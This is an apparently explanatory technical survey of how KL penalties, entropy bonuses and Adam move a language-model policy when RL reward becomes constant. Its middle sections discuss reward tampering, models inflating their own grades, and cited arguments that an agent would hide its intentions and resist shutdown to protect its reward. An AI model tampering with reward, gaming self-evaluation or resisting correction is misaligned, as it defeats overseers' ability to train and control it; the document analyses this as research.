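A long stretch of zero gradients also makes Adam overreact to the next nonzero one. After about 10,000 zeros with $\beta_2 = 0.999$, almost nothing is left in $v$. If the policy then fails once and a single batch has a reward gradient, the first step is

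$$\eta\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}} \approx 3.2\eta,$$

according to the formula that Kingma and Ba give for this case. Momentum carries on from there, and the one batch moves the weight by about $32\eta$ in total. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the total is about $6\eta$.

In *Adam on Local Time*, Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024) find that such jumps in gradient size cause large updates that hurt performance in reinforcement learning, so they restart Adam's step counter whenever the training target changes. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) traces sudden rises in loss to the same slow response of $v$. A larger $\beta_2$ makes $v$ respond more slowly.

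### Noise, ε, clipping and schedules

The delay calculation assumes that the regularizer's gradient points the same way at every update. Noise in the gradient increases $\sqrt v$, which makes the average step smaller. For the two-action policy with a correct reverse-KL gradient and eight samples per update, the average step is 78% of full size at $p = 0.9$ but about 10% at $p = 0.999$, where nearly all the pull comes from rare draws of B.

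If the average gradient is zero, as with the k1 estimate in the loss, Adam amplifies pure noise. After the delay, the policy takes a random walk whose typical distance after $n$ updates is $\eta\sqrt n$, whatever $\beta$ is. Over 10,000 updates, that distance is $100\eta$, compared with up to $10{,}000\eta$ for a steady gradient.

Occasional reward gradients also slow the drift. If one update in 100 has a reward gradient 1,000 times as large as the regularizer's, and $\beta_2$ is 0.999, $\sqrt v$ stays about 100 times as large as the regularizer's gradient, so the regularizer moves the weight at about 1% of full speed. A run in which a few prompts still have varying rewards may therefore drift far less than one in which reward is constant on every prompt.

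Adam turns small gradients into full-sized steps only if they are well above its small constant $\epsilon$. A steady gradient equal to $\epsilon$ produces half-sized steps. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, a gradient of $10^{-11}$ produces steps a thousandth of full size, however long it acts alone, so the regularizer's coefficient again determines how fast the policy drifts. The summary of *MiniMax-M1* reports gradients from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-5}$, and the model's developers lowered $\epsilon$ to $10^{-15}$ because training with the usual settings had failed to converge. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) notes that reinforcement learning often uses a larger $\epsilon$ than supervised learning, which would weaken the effect of a weak regularizer further.

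Gradient clipping shortens the delay. *AReaL-TIK* scales any gradient whose overall length exceeds 0.5 down to 0.5. If the reward gradient has length 5 and the regularizer's has length 0.005, clipping cuts the ratio between the gradients that enter $v$ from 1,000 to 100. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the delay falls by about 4,600 updates.

A learning-rate schedule can end the drift. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) trains game-playing agents with an entropy bonus and lowers the learning rate linearly to zero. Under this schedule, if full-sized drift begins with 1,000 updates left, the policy moves as far as it would in 500 updates at the rate in use when that drift began. *AReaL-TIK* lowers the rate only to a tenth of its peak, so drift continues slowly until the run ends.

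Unless the learning rate decays, Adam may not keep the policy at the regularizer's end point once it gets there. Bai and colleagues found that Adam converged on the quadratic function $x^2/2$ and then produced spikes in the loss. The same could happen with a KL penalty, which is roughly quadratic near the reference policy.

### An L2 penalty under Adam

An *L2 penalty* adds the squared weights to the loss. With plain gradient steps, this is equivalent to weight decay, but under Adam the two behave very differently once reward is constant. Loshchilov and Hutter point out that popular libraries implemented the L2 penalty under the name "weight decay".

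The L2 penalty contributes $\lambda\theta$ to the gradient, so Adam divides it by $\sqrt v$ along with the rest of the gradient. While rewards vary, this weakens the penalty on weights with large gradients, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Once the penalty is the only gradient left, every weight moves toward zero by about $\eta$ per update, regardless of its size or $\lambda$, so small weights reach zero first. At $\eta = 10^{-6}$, a weight of 0.02 would reach zero in about 20,000 updates after the delay. Decoupled decay shrinks all weights by the same fraction, and at the same $\eta$ with $\lambda = 0.01$, it would take 69 million updates to halve them.

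Decoupled decay never enters $v$, so it isn't delayed while the old gradients fade and doesn't speed up afterward. It depends on the learning rate, so a schedule that ends at zero stops it. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) proposes lowering $\lambda$ in proportion to the learning rate in all layers except the last. Under a linear schedule to zero, that would cut the remaining decay by another third.

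### KL coefficients that adjust themselves

Some programs change $\beta$ during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) did this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, because runs with the same $\beta$ sometimes ended at very different distances from the reference. Their rule is

$$e = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}-D_{\mathrm{target}}}{D_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big), \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta\,(1+0.1e).$$

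The coefficient can change by at most 2% per batch. In one experiment the target was 8 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), so $\beta$ falls at the maximum rate whenever the divergence is below 6.4. From then on, the coefficients of all future batches add up to

$$\beta\,(1+0.98+0.98^2+\dots) = 50\beta.$$

With plain gradient steps, the penalty can pull the policy only as far as about 50 more batches at the current coefficient would. In the two-action policy at $p = 0.9$, with a learning rate of 1, $\beta = 0.001$ and one update per batch, that is less than 0.5% of the remaining distance to the reference in $\theta$. The policy therefore stops below the target divergence but well short of the reference. A fixed $\beta$ would keep pulling it back, as happened in a Skywork-OR1 run.

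This rule can fail under Adam, which divides its steps by $\sqrt v$. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch with one update per pass, so with $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $\sqrt v$ can fall by at most 0.2% per batch. The gradient shrinks ten times faster, by 2% per batch, so the remaining pull comes to about 55 batches' worth instead of 50. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, however, $\sqrt v$ can fall by almost 10% per batch, which is fast enough to track the gradient. The steps then stay at about 94% of full size until the gradient is close to $\epsilon$. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would also cancel the shrinking $\beta$ if the penalty were part of the reward.

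If the divergence starts well above the target, the rule raises $\beta$ about sevenfold in 100 batches, which speeds up the return to the target. The KL term can come to dominate the reward even when rewards vary. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), this happened with an adaptive coefficient that started at 0.05, so reward began to drop midway through training.

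The newer controller in *Pixelis* (2026), a paper on visual reasoning, aims for a divergence of 0.15 per token and never lets the coefficient $\beta$ fall below 0.001. So under constant reward, the divergence would fall below the target and the policy would continue toward the reference. With Adam, the low minimum would mainly delay this drift.

### Entropy targets

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) added a self-adjusting entropy coefficient, $\tau$, to soft actor-critic in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*. The algorithm raises $\tau$ while the policy's average entropy is below a target and lowers it while the entropy is above. $\tau$ can't go below zero. Under constant reward, a policy that starts below the target becomes more random until its entropy reaches the target. The entropy then overshoots because $\tau$ takes time to fall.

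Haarnoja and colleagues set no upper limit on entropy because the policy with the highest return is normally deterministic, so maximizing reward lowers entropy to the target. With constant reward, nothing lowers the entropy, so a policy that starts above the target stays roughly where it is once $\tau$ has reached zero.

The usual entropy target is minus the number of action dimensions, which is far from uniform randomness. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023), for example, an underwater vehicle's controller has 18 dimensions and a target of −18, or −1 per dimension. If each dimension runs from −1 to 1, a policy that chose uniformly within about 18% of that range would have an entropy of −1 per dimension.

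Skywork-OR1 uses a simpler rule with a target entropy of 0.2 per token. The entropy coefficient starts at zero, rises by 0.005 per step while entropy is below the target and falls by 0.005 while it is above. The entropy term is active only when entropy is at or below 0.2, so drift toward randomness stops just above that value. For the two-action policy, an entropy of 0.2 corresponds to $p = 0.95$, so a policy that starts at 0.99 would drift down to about 0.95 and stop. Skywork-OR1 also drops groups in which every response gets the same reward, so if reward were constant on every prompt, no groups would be left for the entropy term to act on.

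He, Liu and colleagues introduced the target because fixed coefficients were hard to set. At 0.0001, entropy fell toward zero. At every value they tried from 0.0005 to 0.01, entropy eventually rose sharply and the model collapsed, although its rewards still varied. With a coefficient of 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one mathematics dataset but rose steadily on another. Even with the adaptive rule, entropy remained unstable with four updates per batch, and they recommend the rule only for one or two.

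A more recent controller has no effect under constant reward. *EntroPIC* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) relies on the observation that training on successful responses lowers entropy and training on failed ones raises it. The method gives more weight to successes when entropy is too high and to failures when it is too low. The correction combines the current gap between entropy and its target with a hundredth of the sum of past gaps, and it applies only to tokens with a probability above 95%. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the method held entropy at its target of 0.1, while Skywork-OR1's rule only kept it above the target. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 58.7%, compared with 56.9% for Skywork-OR1's rule and 55.2% for plain GRPO.

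The correction multiplies the size of each advantage, so it has no effect when all advantages are zero. With no other regularizer, the policy would stop changing once the optimizer's remaining momentum ran out, even if its entropy was far from the target. But the sum of past entropy errors would keep growing. If entropy stayed 0.1 below the target for 1,000 steps, the correction would change by 1, enough to remove successful high-probability tokens from the first updates after rewards began to differ again.

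## Which learned behaviors are kept and which are lost

If reward is constant everywhere, a policy trained with both a KL penalty and an entropy bonus becomes a more random version of its reference policy. On the training prompts, it eventually loses everything that reinforcement learning added. If reward is constant only where the policy goes, the policy mostly keeps the behaviors that the reward depends on, because losing one causes failures that training then corrects. It is most likely to lose behaviors that never affected the reward and skills that the training prompts no longer exercise.

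### The end point with both regularizers

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives an identity that lets us merge the two terms:

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi)+\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y).$$

So a KL penalty is an entropy bonus plus a bonus for outputs that are likely under the reference. The full objective becomes

$$J = \sum_y \pi(y)\big[r(y)+\beta\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]+(\beta+\tau)H(\pi).$$

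*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for the KL penalty alone, and the same steps work here. Differentiate with respect to each $\pi(y)$, with a multiplier $\mu$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$r(y)+\beta\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)-(\beta+\tau)\big(\ln\pi(y)+1\big)+\mu = 0.$$

Solving for $\ln\pi(y)$ and exponentiating gives

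$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\tau)}\,e^{r(y)/(\beta+\tau)}.$$

With a constant reward the exponential cancels, which leaves the reference policy sampled at a higher *temperature*. Sampling at temperature $T$ means raising every probability to the power $1/T$ and renormalizing, and here

$$T = 1+\frac{\tau}{\beta}.$$

The ratio $\tau/\beta$ of the entropy coefficient to the KL coefficient determines how close the policy drifts to the reference or to uniform randomness. The temperature is 1 without an entropy bonus, which gives the reference policy, and infinite without a KL penalty, which gives the uniform policy. Equal coefficients give a temperature of 2, whether both are 0.001 or both are 0.1. In the two-action policy, a temperature of 2 moves the end point only from 0.6 to 0.55.

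Temperature 2 does much more damage to a language model. Suppose the reference gives the best next token a probability of 90%, splits 9% among ten plausible alternatives and spreads the last 1% evenly over 100,000 unsuitable tokens. At temperature 2, the unsuitable tokens' total probability rises to 94%. If the entropy coefficient $\tau$ is a tenth of the KL coefficient $\beta$, the temperature is 1.1 and their total is 4%. Real models don't spread the last 1% so evenly, which makes the effect smaller, but an entropy coefficient as large as the KL coefficient would probably still produce gibberish.

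The formula assumes the exact reverse KL. If the loss uses k3, the penalty acts as forward KL, so the final policy isn't exactly the reference policy at a different temperature. If the penalty is part of a reward that GRPO normalizes, $\beta$ no longer sets the penalty's strength. The formula applies to each next-token choice if the program computes the entropy and KL terms token by token, and to whole responses if both terms are part of the return. It also omits weight decay, which hardly matters for language models at typical settings.

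### How much reward it takes to protect a behavior

The same formula covers rewards that still differ. For two behaviors A and B, the final log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{(r_A-r_B)+\beta\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}}{\beta+\tau}.$$

Behavior A stays more common than behavior B if A's reward exceeds B's by more than $\beta$ times the reference policy's log-odds in favor of B. Suppose the reference produces A once in a billion attempts and B otherwise, which gives log-odds of about 20.7. At $\beta = 0.001$, an extra reward of 0.021 is enough to keep A more common. At $\beta = 0.05$, A needs an extra 1.04, so a difference of 1 between the rewards for right and wrong answers is slightly too small. The behaviors that reinforcement learning changed most therefore need the most extra reward to persist.

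### An agent that tampers with its reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes agents that change the program that computes their reward, or that program's output. Suppose the reference policy takes such an action 1% of the time and training uses only a KL penalty.

If the agent has to keep up the tampering, the action earns 1 and everything else earns 0. The final odds of tampering are

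$$\frac{1}{99}\,e^{1/\beta}.$$

The agent tampers 99.6% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ (odds of 222 to 1) and 2.7% of the time at $\beta = 1$.

If a single act of tampering permanently sets the reward to 1, every later action earns 1 whether or not the agent tampers again. The probability of the tampering action then returns to 1% for any $\beta$.

One percent may be high for a real model. Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks with easily exploited rewards and then gave it a chance to alter its own reward, which it had never had in training. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%. A model trained only to be helpful never tried in 100,000 trials, which suggests a rate below about 0.003%. The table gives the end points for reference policies with different rates:

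| Reference tampers | Must keep it up, $\beta = 0.1$ | Must keep it up, $\beta = 1$ | Fixed for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 2.7% | 1% |
| 0.14% | 96.8% | 0.37% | 0.14% |
| 0.001% | 18% | 0.0027% | 0.001% |

These are end points, and training can move toward the "must keep it up" columns only after the policy has sampled the action at least once. If the action has a probability of 0.001%, about one in 12,500 groups of eight samples would contain it.

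When the program subtracts the KL penalty from the score to compute the reward, an agent that sets the score to a constant before the subtraction leaves the penalty in place, and the penalty still pulls the policy toward the reference. If the agent sets the final reward to a constant, it removes the penalty as well, and the policy doesn't return to the reference.

### Would such an agent go idle?

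*Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) reports the belief that a machine able to produce its own reward would no longer be driven to do anything useful. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* reproduces the best-known version, a joke by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task harder than hacking its reward function.

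The historical example is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s to make discoveries by changing its own rules. Lenat often left it running overnight and found it "dead" in the morning. As Yampolskiy recounts, it had changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making new discoveries, and it then avoided errors by doing nothing.

But Eurisko's score depended on whether it acted. Under its new rules, doing nothing guaranteed a perfect score and any activity risked an error, so it went idle. An agent whose reward is the same whatever it does has no such reason to stop acting.

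Other researchers expect an agent that tampers with its reward to remain active afterward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that an agent with an easy way to get high reward "won't be inclined to stop". In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) explain why an advanced agent might start tampering. If people send a large reward when they are satisfied, the agent's observations can never rule out that what matters is the reward being sent, rather than the people being satisfied. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) builds on their argument, adding that an agent that wants maximal reward forever also has to keep people from shutting it down or undoing the change, and needs electricity and spare parts. It would therefore hide its intentions until it had enough power to succeed.

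The two sides mostly disagree about whether the reward could still fall. If people can restore the original reward, the reward stays constant only as long as the agent stops them. Guarding the reward is then like tampering that the agent has to sustain, and a weak KL penalty barely reduces it. If nothing can ever change the reward, guarding earns no extra reward, and the penalty removes guarding along with everything else the agent learned. A real computer can always lose power, so this second case is hard to achieve outside a thought experiment.

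The formula only shows where continued training leads, though. The critics describe a policy that already plans ahead for reward, which could do a lot before further training changed it much. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that a trained agent keeps pursuing the reward it expects even if none arrives.

Some people doubt that a capable agent would tamper with its reward. *The Lebowski Theorem*, a forum post, describes Steve Omohundro's example of a chess machine that wants to win games. It wouldn't add to its own win counter, since that wins no games. The post also includes the reply that training rewards the counter, so there is little reason to expect the machine to care about anything else. Which is right depends on what goal the training produced. Either way, if someone else froze the counter, the machine would at first keep playing as before, and a KL penalty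 would then slowly return its play to that of the reference policy.

### How failures bring a behavior back

Suppose a policy solves a prompt so reliably that every group has zero reward variance. The regularizers slowly raise the probability of a wrong answer until one of eight sampled responses fails. As in the first GRPO example, the failed response gets an advantage of −2.65. Training then makes that response less likely and the correct answers more likely, and the group returns to zero variance. In general, a single failure among $G$ responses gets an advantage of $-\sqrt{G-1}$, which is −7.9 for groups of 64.

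This correction is far stronger than the drift that caused it. In the two-action policy, GRPO's reward gradient for one group equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.33 here. At $p = 0.99$, a reverse-KL penalty with $\beta = 0.001$ and a reference of 0.6 produces an opposing gradient of about 0.00004. With plain gradient steps, one failure therefore undoes about 8,000 updates of drift. About one group in 13 contains a failure at this $p$.

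Adam changes the size of the correction but not the outcome. If each update uses one group, the failure moves the weight back by only 6 full-sized steps for $\beta_2 = 0.95$ or 32 for $\beta_2 = 0.999$, as calculated earlier. But the failure's large gradient also enters $v$, which keeps the regularizer's steps below full size for roughly another 290 or 11,000 updates, respectively.

A small failure rate can persist under a forward-KL penalty. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies training with a checker that makes mistakes. Without a KL penalty, the probability of a wrong answer goes to 0 or 1, but with a forward-KL penalty of any strength it settles at a single stable value in between. In the paper's two-action example with groups of eight, that value is about 0.015% at $\beta = 0.001$ and 0.75% at $\beta = 0.05$.

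### When failures don't bring it back

Training can correct only the failures it samples. If a policy fails once in 10,000 responses and each batch has 512 responses, training samples a failure about once every 20 batches. If the behavior matters only for prompts that are no longer in the training set, it never samples a failure.

The correction also needs some successes. If the policy drifts or jumps to a point where all eight responses fail, the advantages are zero again and the reward gradient can't move it back. If a policy succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, all eight responses fail in 99.2% of its groups. A single success in a group would get an advantage of +2.65, so recovery is possible but could take a long time.

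A KL penalty pulls a failing policy back toward a reference policy that probably solves some prompts, so rewards vary again. An entropy bonus instead pulls the policy toward uniform randomness, where a correct answer is even less likely.

Even a KL penalty toward the base model can act too late to preserve the best response. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem with one prompt, where the base model gives the best response at least a sixth of the time. A plain policy gradient steadily raises the average reward but makes the best response exponentially rare along the way. This happens with exact gradients and with a KL penalty. The penalty must be weak for the policy to be able to reach a near-maximal reward, but a weak penalty has a significant effect only after the best response has almost disappeared.

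An example from Mei and colleagues suggests how this can happen. Three actions earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that starts with a 5% chance of choosing the best action and a 1% chance of choosing the second best converges quickly. But if those percentages are swapped, the second-best action's logit initially rises faster because the policy chooses that action more often. Once that action dominates, the average reward is close to 0.9, so the best action has only a small advantage.

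Huang and colleagues propose periodically resetting the reference to the current policy, which allows a stronger penalty without holding back learning. Under constant reward, the policy would return only to its latest reference, so it would keep whatever it had learned by the last reset.

### Behaviors the reward never depended on

When reward depends only on correctness, a policy can replace one correct response with another without losing reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that without regularizers, every distribution over the correct responses earns the same maximal reward. As stated, the paper's proposition is stronger: the optimal policy puts all its probability on one response. However, the proof shows only that this policy is one of many optimal ones.

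When all correct responses earn the same reward, the regularizers determine how likely each one is. With a KL penalty alone, correct responses end up in the same proportions as in the reference policy, and an entropy bonus makes those proportions more even. The regularizers can therefore change tone, length, layout, readability and the choice of method, unless the checker depends on them. In a study that trained a model on a single mathematics problem, for example, its answers to that problem became unreadable but stayed correct.

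Returning to the reference policy can improve diversity among correct answers. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with six values of the penalty coefficient $\beta$ between 0.001 and 0.3. On a task called PantryPlan, the initial policy scored 0.91 for diversity among correct answers. Training with $\beta = 0.3$ kept diversity at 0.93, and at least one of eight attempts was correct on 82.5% of problems. A method that rehearsed stored solutions had a diversity of 0.56 and a correct attempt on 79.7% of problems. On MathIR, however, the same penalty reduced the share of problems with a correct attempt to 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for the rehearsal method.

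The formula probably explains the difference. At $\beta = 0.3$, the reward can multiply the odds of a correct answer by at most 28. That is enough if the reference is often right, but if it is right 1% of the time, training can raise that to only 22%.

Reward tampering can expose more behaviors to loss. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) found that models inflated their own grades when those grades determined the reward. If a model always gives itself full marks, training preserves that habit because the reward depends on it. The quality of the model's answers no longer affects the reward, so it is as exposed to loss as tone or layout.

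### Skills that training no longer exercises

The other group at risk is skills that the current prompts don't call for. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence: medical images, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO and no KL penalty averaged 59.3% when tested on each task right after training on it, but 48.5% when tested on all five at the end. Its final navigation score was 15.3%, down from 20.8% before any of this training.

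The model's average score on 11 benchmarks outside the five tasks also fell, from 59.5% to 53.1%. Its score rose by 8 points on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, but fell by 18 on a test of describing charts and by 21 on one of everyday photographs.

A KL penalty on the current task's prompts helped this model somewhat. It learned slightly less (58.7%) but finished at 52.2%. But across three model sizes, Luo and colleagues found no consistent gain in final accuracy. They argue that such a penalty measures change on the wrong prompts, since forgetting depends on how behavior changes on the *old* ones. If $K$ is the KL divergence over a whole response to an old prompt, and reward lies between 0 and 1, their bound implies that average reward on the old task can fall by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. This limit is 10 percentage points when $K$ is 0.02 and 100 when $K$ is 2.

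Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of the penalty in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*. They found that open reasoning models had become worse at perception and faithfulness, and they recommend mixing general data back into training.

Rewards still varied in these experiments, so the reward gradient probably caused most of the forgetting. The experiments show which skills are unprotected against forgetting, but not how fast a regularizer alone would weaken them.

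Reinforcement learning doesn't always cause forgetting. *VerIF* (2025) trained models to follow instructions and found no general decline in their other abilities, while scores on some mathematics and conversation tests improved. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning when both reach the same performance on the new task. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning also preserves more of a 3-billion-parameter model's internal circuits than supervised fine-tuning does, though it learns the new task more slowly.

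Studies disagree about how well the KL divergence on current prompts predicts how much a model has forgotten. Shenfeld and colleagues report a strong relationship in *RL's Razor*, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts at $R^2 = 0.96$. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52, or $R^2 = 0.27$. The lower figure is the safer guide for language models because it comes from ordinary language-model tasks, whereas *Retaining by Doing* describes the evidence in *RL's Razor* as mostly from synthetic tasks.

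Even a strong relationship between KL divergence and forgetting could break down under constant reward. These studies measured policies that had moved away from their starting point. A KL penalty would bring the divergence on current prompts back toward zero, but behavior on other prompts could stay changed, as in the earlier cooking example. A low KL on current prompts wouldn't show that the model had recovered its old skills.

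Luo and colleagues' method penalizes changes in the weights instead. After each task, it marks the weights that changed most, and during later tasks it penalizes moving them from their latest saved values. With this method, the 4-billion-parameter model finished the five tasks at 67.3%. If reward became constant, the penalty would pull the marked weights back to the last saved model rather than to the one before reinforcement learning. It should therefore preserve earlier skills even on prompts that training no longer includes.

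## What happened when language models were trained without a reward signal

A search of research preprints found no experiment that trains a language model on a task, then makes the reward constant and tracks what happens to the model. The nearest evidence comes from four sets of runs in which the reward was absent, nearly constant, or too weak to oppose a regularizer. Training with only an entropy bonus briefly raised one model's test score, then drove it to zero. A KL penalty pulled a trained model back toward its reference model. A model that had mastered its only training problem kept improving on tests but stopped writing readable solutions to that problem. Another model's accuracy fell to almost zero and stayed there.

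### An entropy bonus with no reward

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained models on copies of a single mathematics problem about wind pressure on a sail. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics. Each step used 128 copies of the problem, with eight responses to each, and made eight updates. The full loss combined GRPO on a right-or-wrong reward with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, each with a coefficient of 0.001, and weight decay of 0.01. The learning rate was $10^{-6}$.

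They then switched the terms on and off. MATH500 is a test of 500 competition problems, and AIME 2024 has 30 harder ones:

| Terms in the training update | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| Weight decay and KL | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Entropy | 63.4 | 8.8 |
| Weight decay, KL and entropy | 65.4 | 7.1 |
| All terms, but with an answer key the model never matches | 64.4 | 9.6 |
| Reward | 71.8 | 15.4 |
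| All terms | 74.8 | 17.5 |

Each figure is the best score from any saved version of the model, so a run that improved and then collapsed appears here at its peak.

With no regularizers, the weights don't change, and the score of 39.8 differs by one problem from the saved starting model's 39.6. (The downloaded model scores 36.0. The training program saves it in float32 instead of bf16, which is enough to change some answers.) Weight decay and the KL penalty should also change almost nothing, and the score of 39.0 fits this. The gradient of the KL penalty is zero at the start because the model starts as its own reference, and at these settings the decay is too small for float32 to represent.

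The clearest case of constant reward is the run with an answer key that no response could match. The loss included the reward term, but every response scored zero, and the model ended up about where the entropy bonus alone had taken it. Two other training problems also almost never produced a reward, one because its answer key was wrong and one because it was too hard. Training on them with the full loss raised the MATH500 score to only 54.0 and 45.0, so the effect of the regularizers depends a lot on the prompt.

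The improvement from the entropy bonus didn't last. Wang and colleagues report that the entropy-only run's score quickly fell to zero because the model's output became random. Theory predicts this result for a bonus computed token by token with nothing to oppose it.

The change happened much faster than the plain-gradient calculations would suggest. The score of 63.4 came after 20 steps, or 160 updates. Wang and colleagues trained with verl, whose default optimizer is AdamW. If an entropy bonus is the only gradient from the first update on, Adam takes full-sized steps immediately, whatever the coefficient. In 160 updates at this learning rate, a weight moves by at most about 0.00016, which is less than 1% of a weight of 0.02. Small changes in very many weights were evidently enough to change the model's answers.

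A policy that had already trained on rewards would probably drift later. If its reward gradients had been 1,000 times larger than the entropy gradient, Adam would delay the drift by roughly 1,700 of these steps with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and about 34 with $\beta_2 = 0.95$. The 20-step figure therefore shows how fast an entropy bonus can act, but not how soon it would act after a reward becomes constant.

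### Why the scores rose first

Wang and colleagues saw the early gain in three models. The table compares each model with its saved starting version on six mathematics tests. They sampled at temperature 0 on MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, so the model always wrote its most likely next token. They sampled at temperature 0.6 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023.

| Model | Steps with entropy only | MATH500 | Average gain at temperature 0 | Average gain at temperature 0.6 |
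|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20 | 39.6 to 63.4 | +11.1 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 10 | 41.0 to 47.8 | +3.3 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4 | 52.0 to 57.2 | +3.6 | +0.5 |

All three models improved on every test at temperature 0 and hardly changed, on average, at temperature 0.6. If the entropy bonus had made the models better at mathematics, they should have improved at both temperatures. However, the tests at temperature 0.6 are smaller and mostly harder, so the two sets of results aren't perfectly comparable.

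More likely, the bonus fixed a problem with how the models ended their answers. Wang and colleagues found that the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model repeated itself until it ran out of space in about 40% of its MATH500 responses, and the 7-billion-parameter model did so in about 20%. A model that always chooses the most likely token has trouble leaving a loop, and a push away from near-certain tokens could break the loop. Llama repeated itself in only about 2% of responses, so its seven-point gain needs another explanation.

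Wang and colleagues also suspect format correction, though they leave a rigorous analysis to future work. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a reward for any answer that the checker could read, right or wrong. Its MATH500 score rose to 65.0, close to the result with entropy alone. The share of responses with the final answer in the required box rose from 60% to 94%.

The strongest support comes from *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, in which the same 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 64 to 65 on MATH500 before any training. The two studies evidently tested the model differently, and their starting scores differ by about as much as the entire gain from entropy-only training.

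There is another reason to be careful with MATH-500 scores from Qwen models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Given the first 60% of each problem, the same model could also reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, which suggests that the Qwen model had seen the test before. Researchers disagree about whether contamination, a side effect of clipping or the model's general strength explains the random-reward result, but under any of these explanations a rise in the score is weak evidence of new ability.

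The model trained on a single problem about sails, and its later fall to zero on the 500 test problems is harder to dismiss. An entropy bonus never changes which action is most likely in a policy with a separate logit for each action, so answers at temperature 0 would stay the same until the policy was exactly uniform. The fall must come from shared weights, which let a change made for one prompt alter how the model ranks tokens for other prompts.

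### Almost constant reward on one problem

In the same experiment, with the reward term on and a usable answer key, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was already answering its training problem correctly nearly every time before step 100. This left it almost no reward to gain, yet its average score on the six tests rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With a different training problem, about a circle and a line, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

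Wang and colleagues credit the entropy bonus, arguing that it causes occasional mistakes, which bring the reward gradient back. At 99.5% accuracy, a step with 1,024 responses still includes about five wrong answers. They found that the policy-gradient loss stayed above zero after step 100. Without the entropy bonus, test scores improved little after about step 150. Adding it raised the average score by 2.3 points, and sampling training responses at temperature 1.0 instead of 0.6 added another 0.8.

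The reward was constant only for the answers the policy usually gave. Training kept sampling exceptions that received a different reward, so the model still had a reward signal to learn from. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the entropy bonus makes the model try new ways of answering, and the reward gradient removes those that fail.

The filter accepted any response that ended in the right answer. After about 1,300 steps, the model's responses to the training problem became longer and more random. By step 1,860, they were a jumble of words and symbols in several languages with the correct calculation mixed in. Its answers to test problems remained readable, and it scored 74.0 on MATH500.

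This is the best example of erosion in the four studies. The model still gave correct final answers, which the reward depended on, but lost readability, which the reward ignored. The result also fits the formula for the combined regularizers, because equal KL and entropy coefficients favor a much more random version of the reference policy, and the reward only requires that the answer be correct. But Wang and colleagues don't isolate the cause. They call the change overfitting, and more than a million samples of one problem could plausibly cause that without the regularizers.

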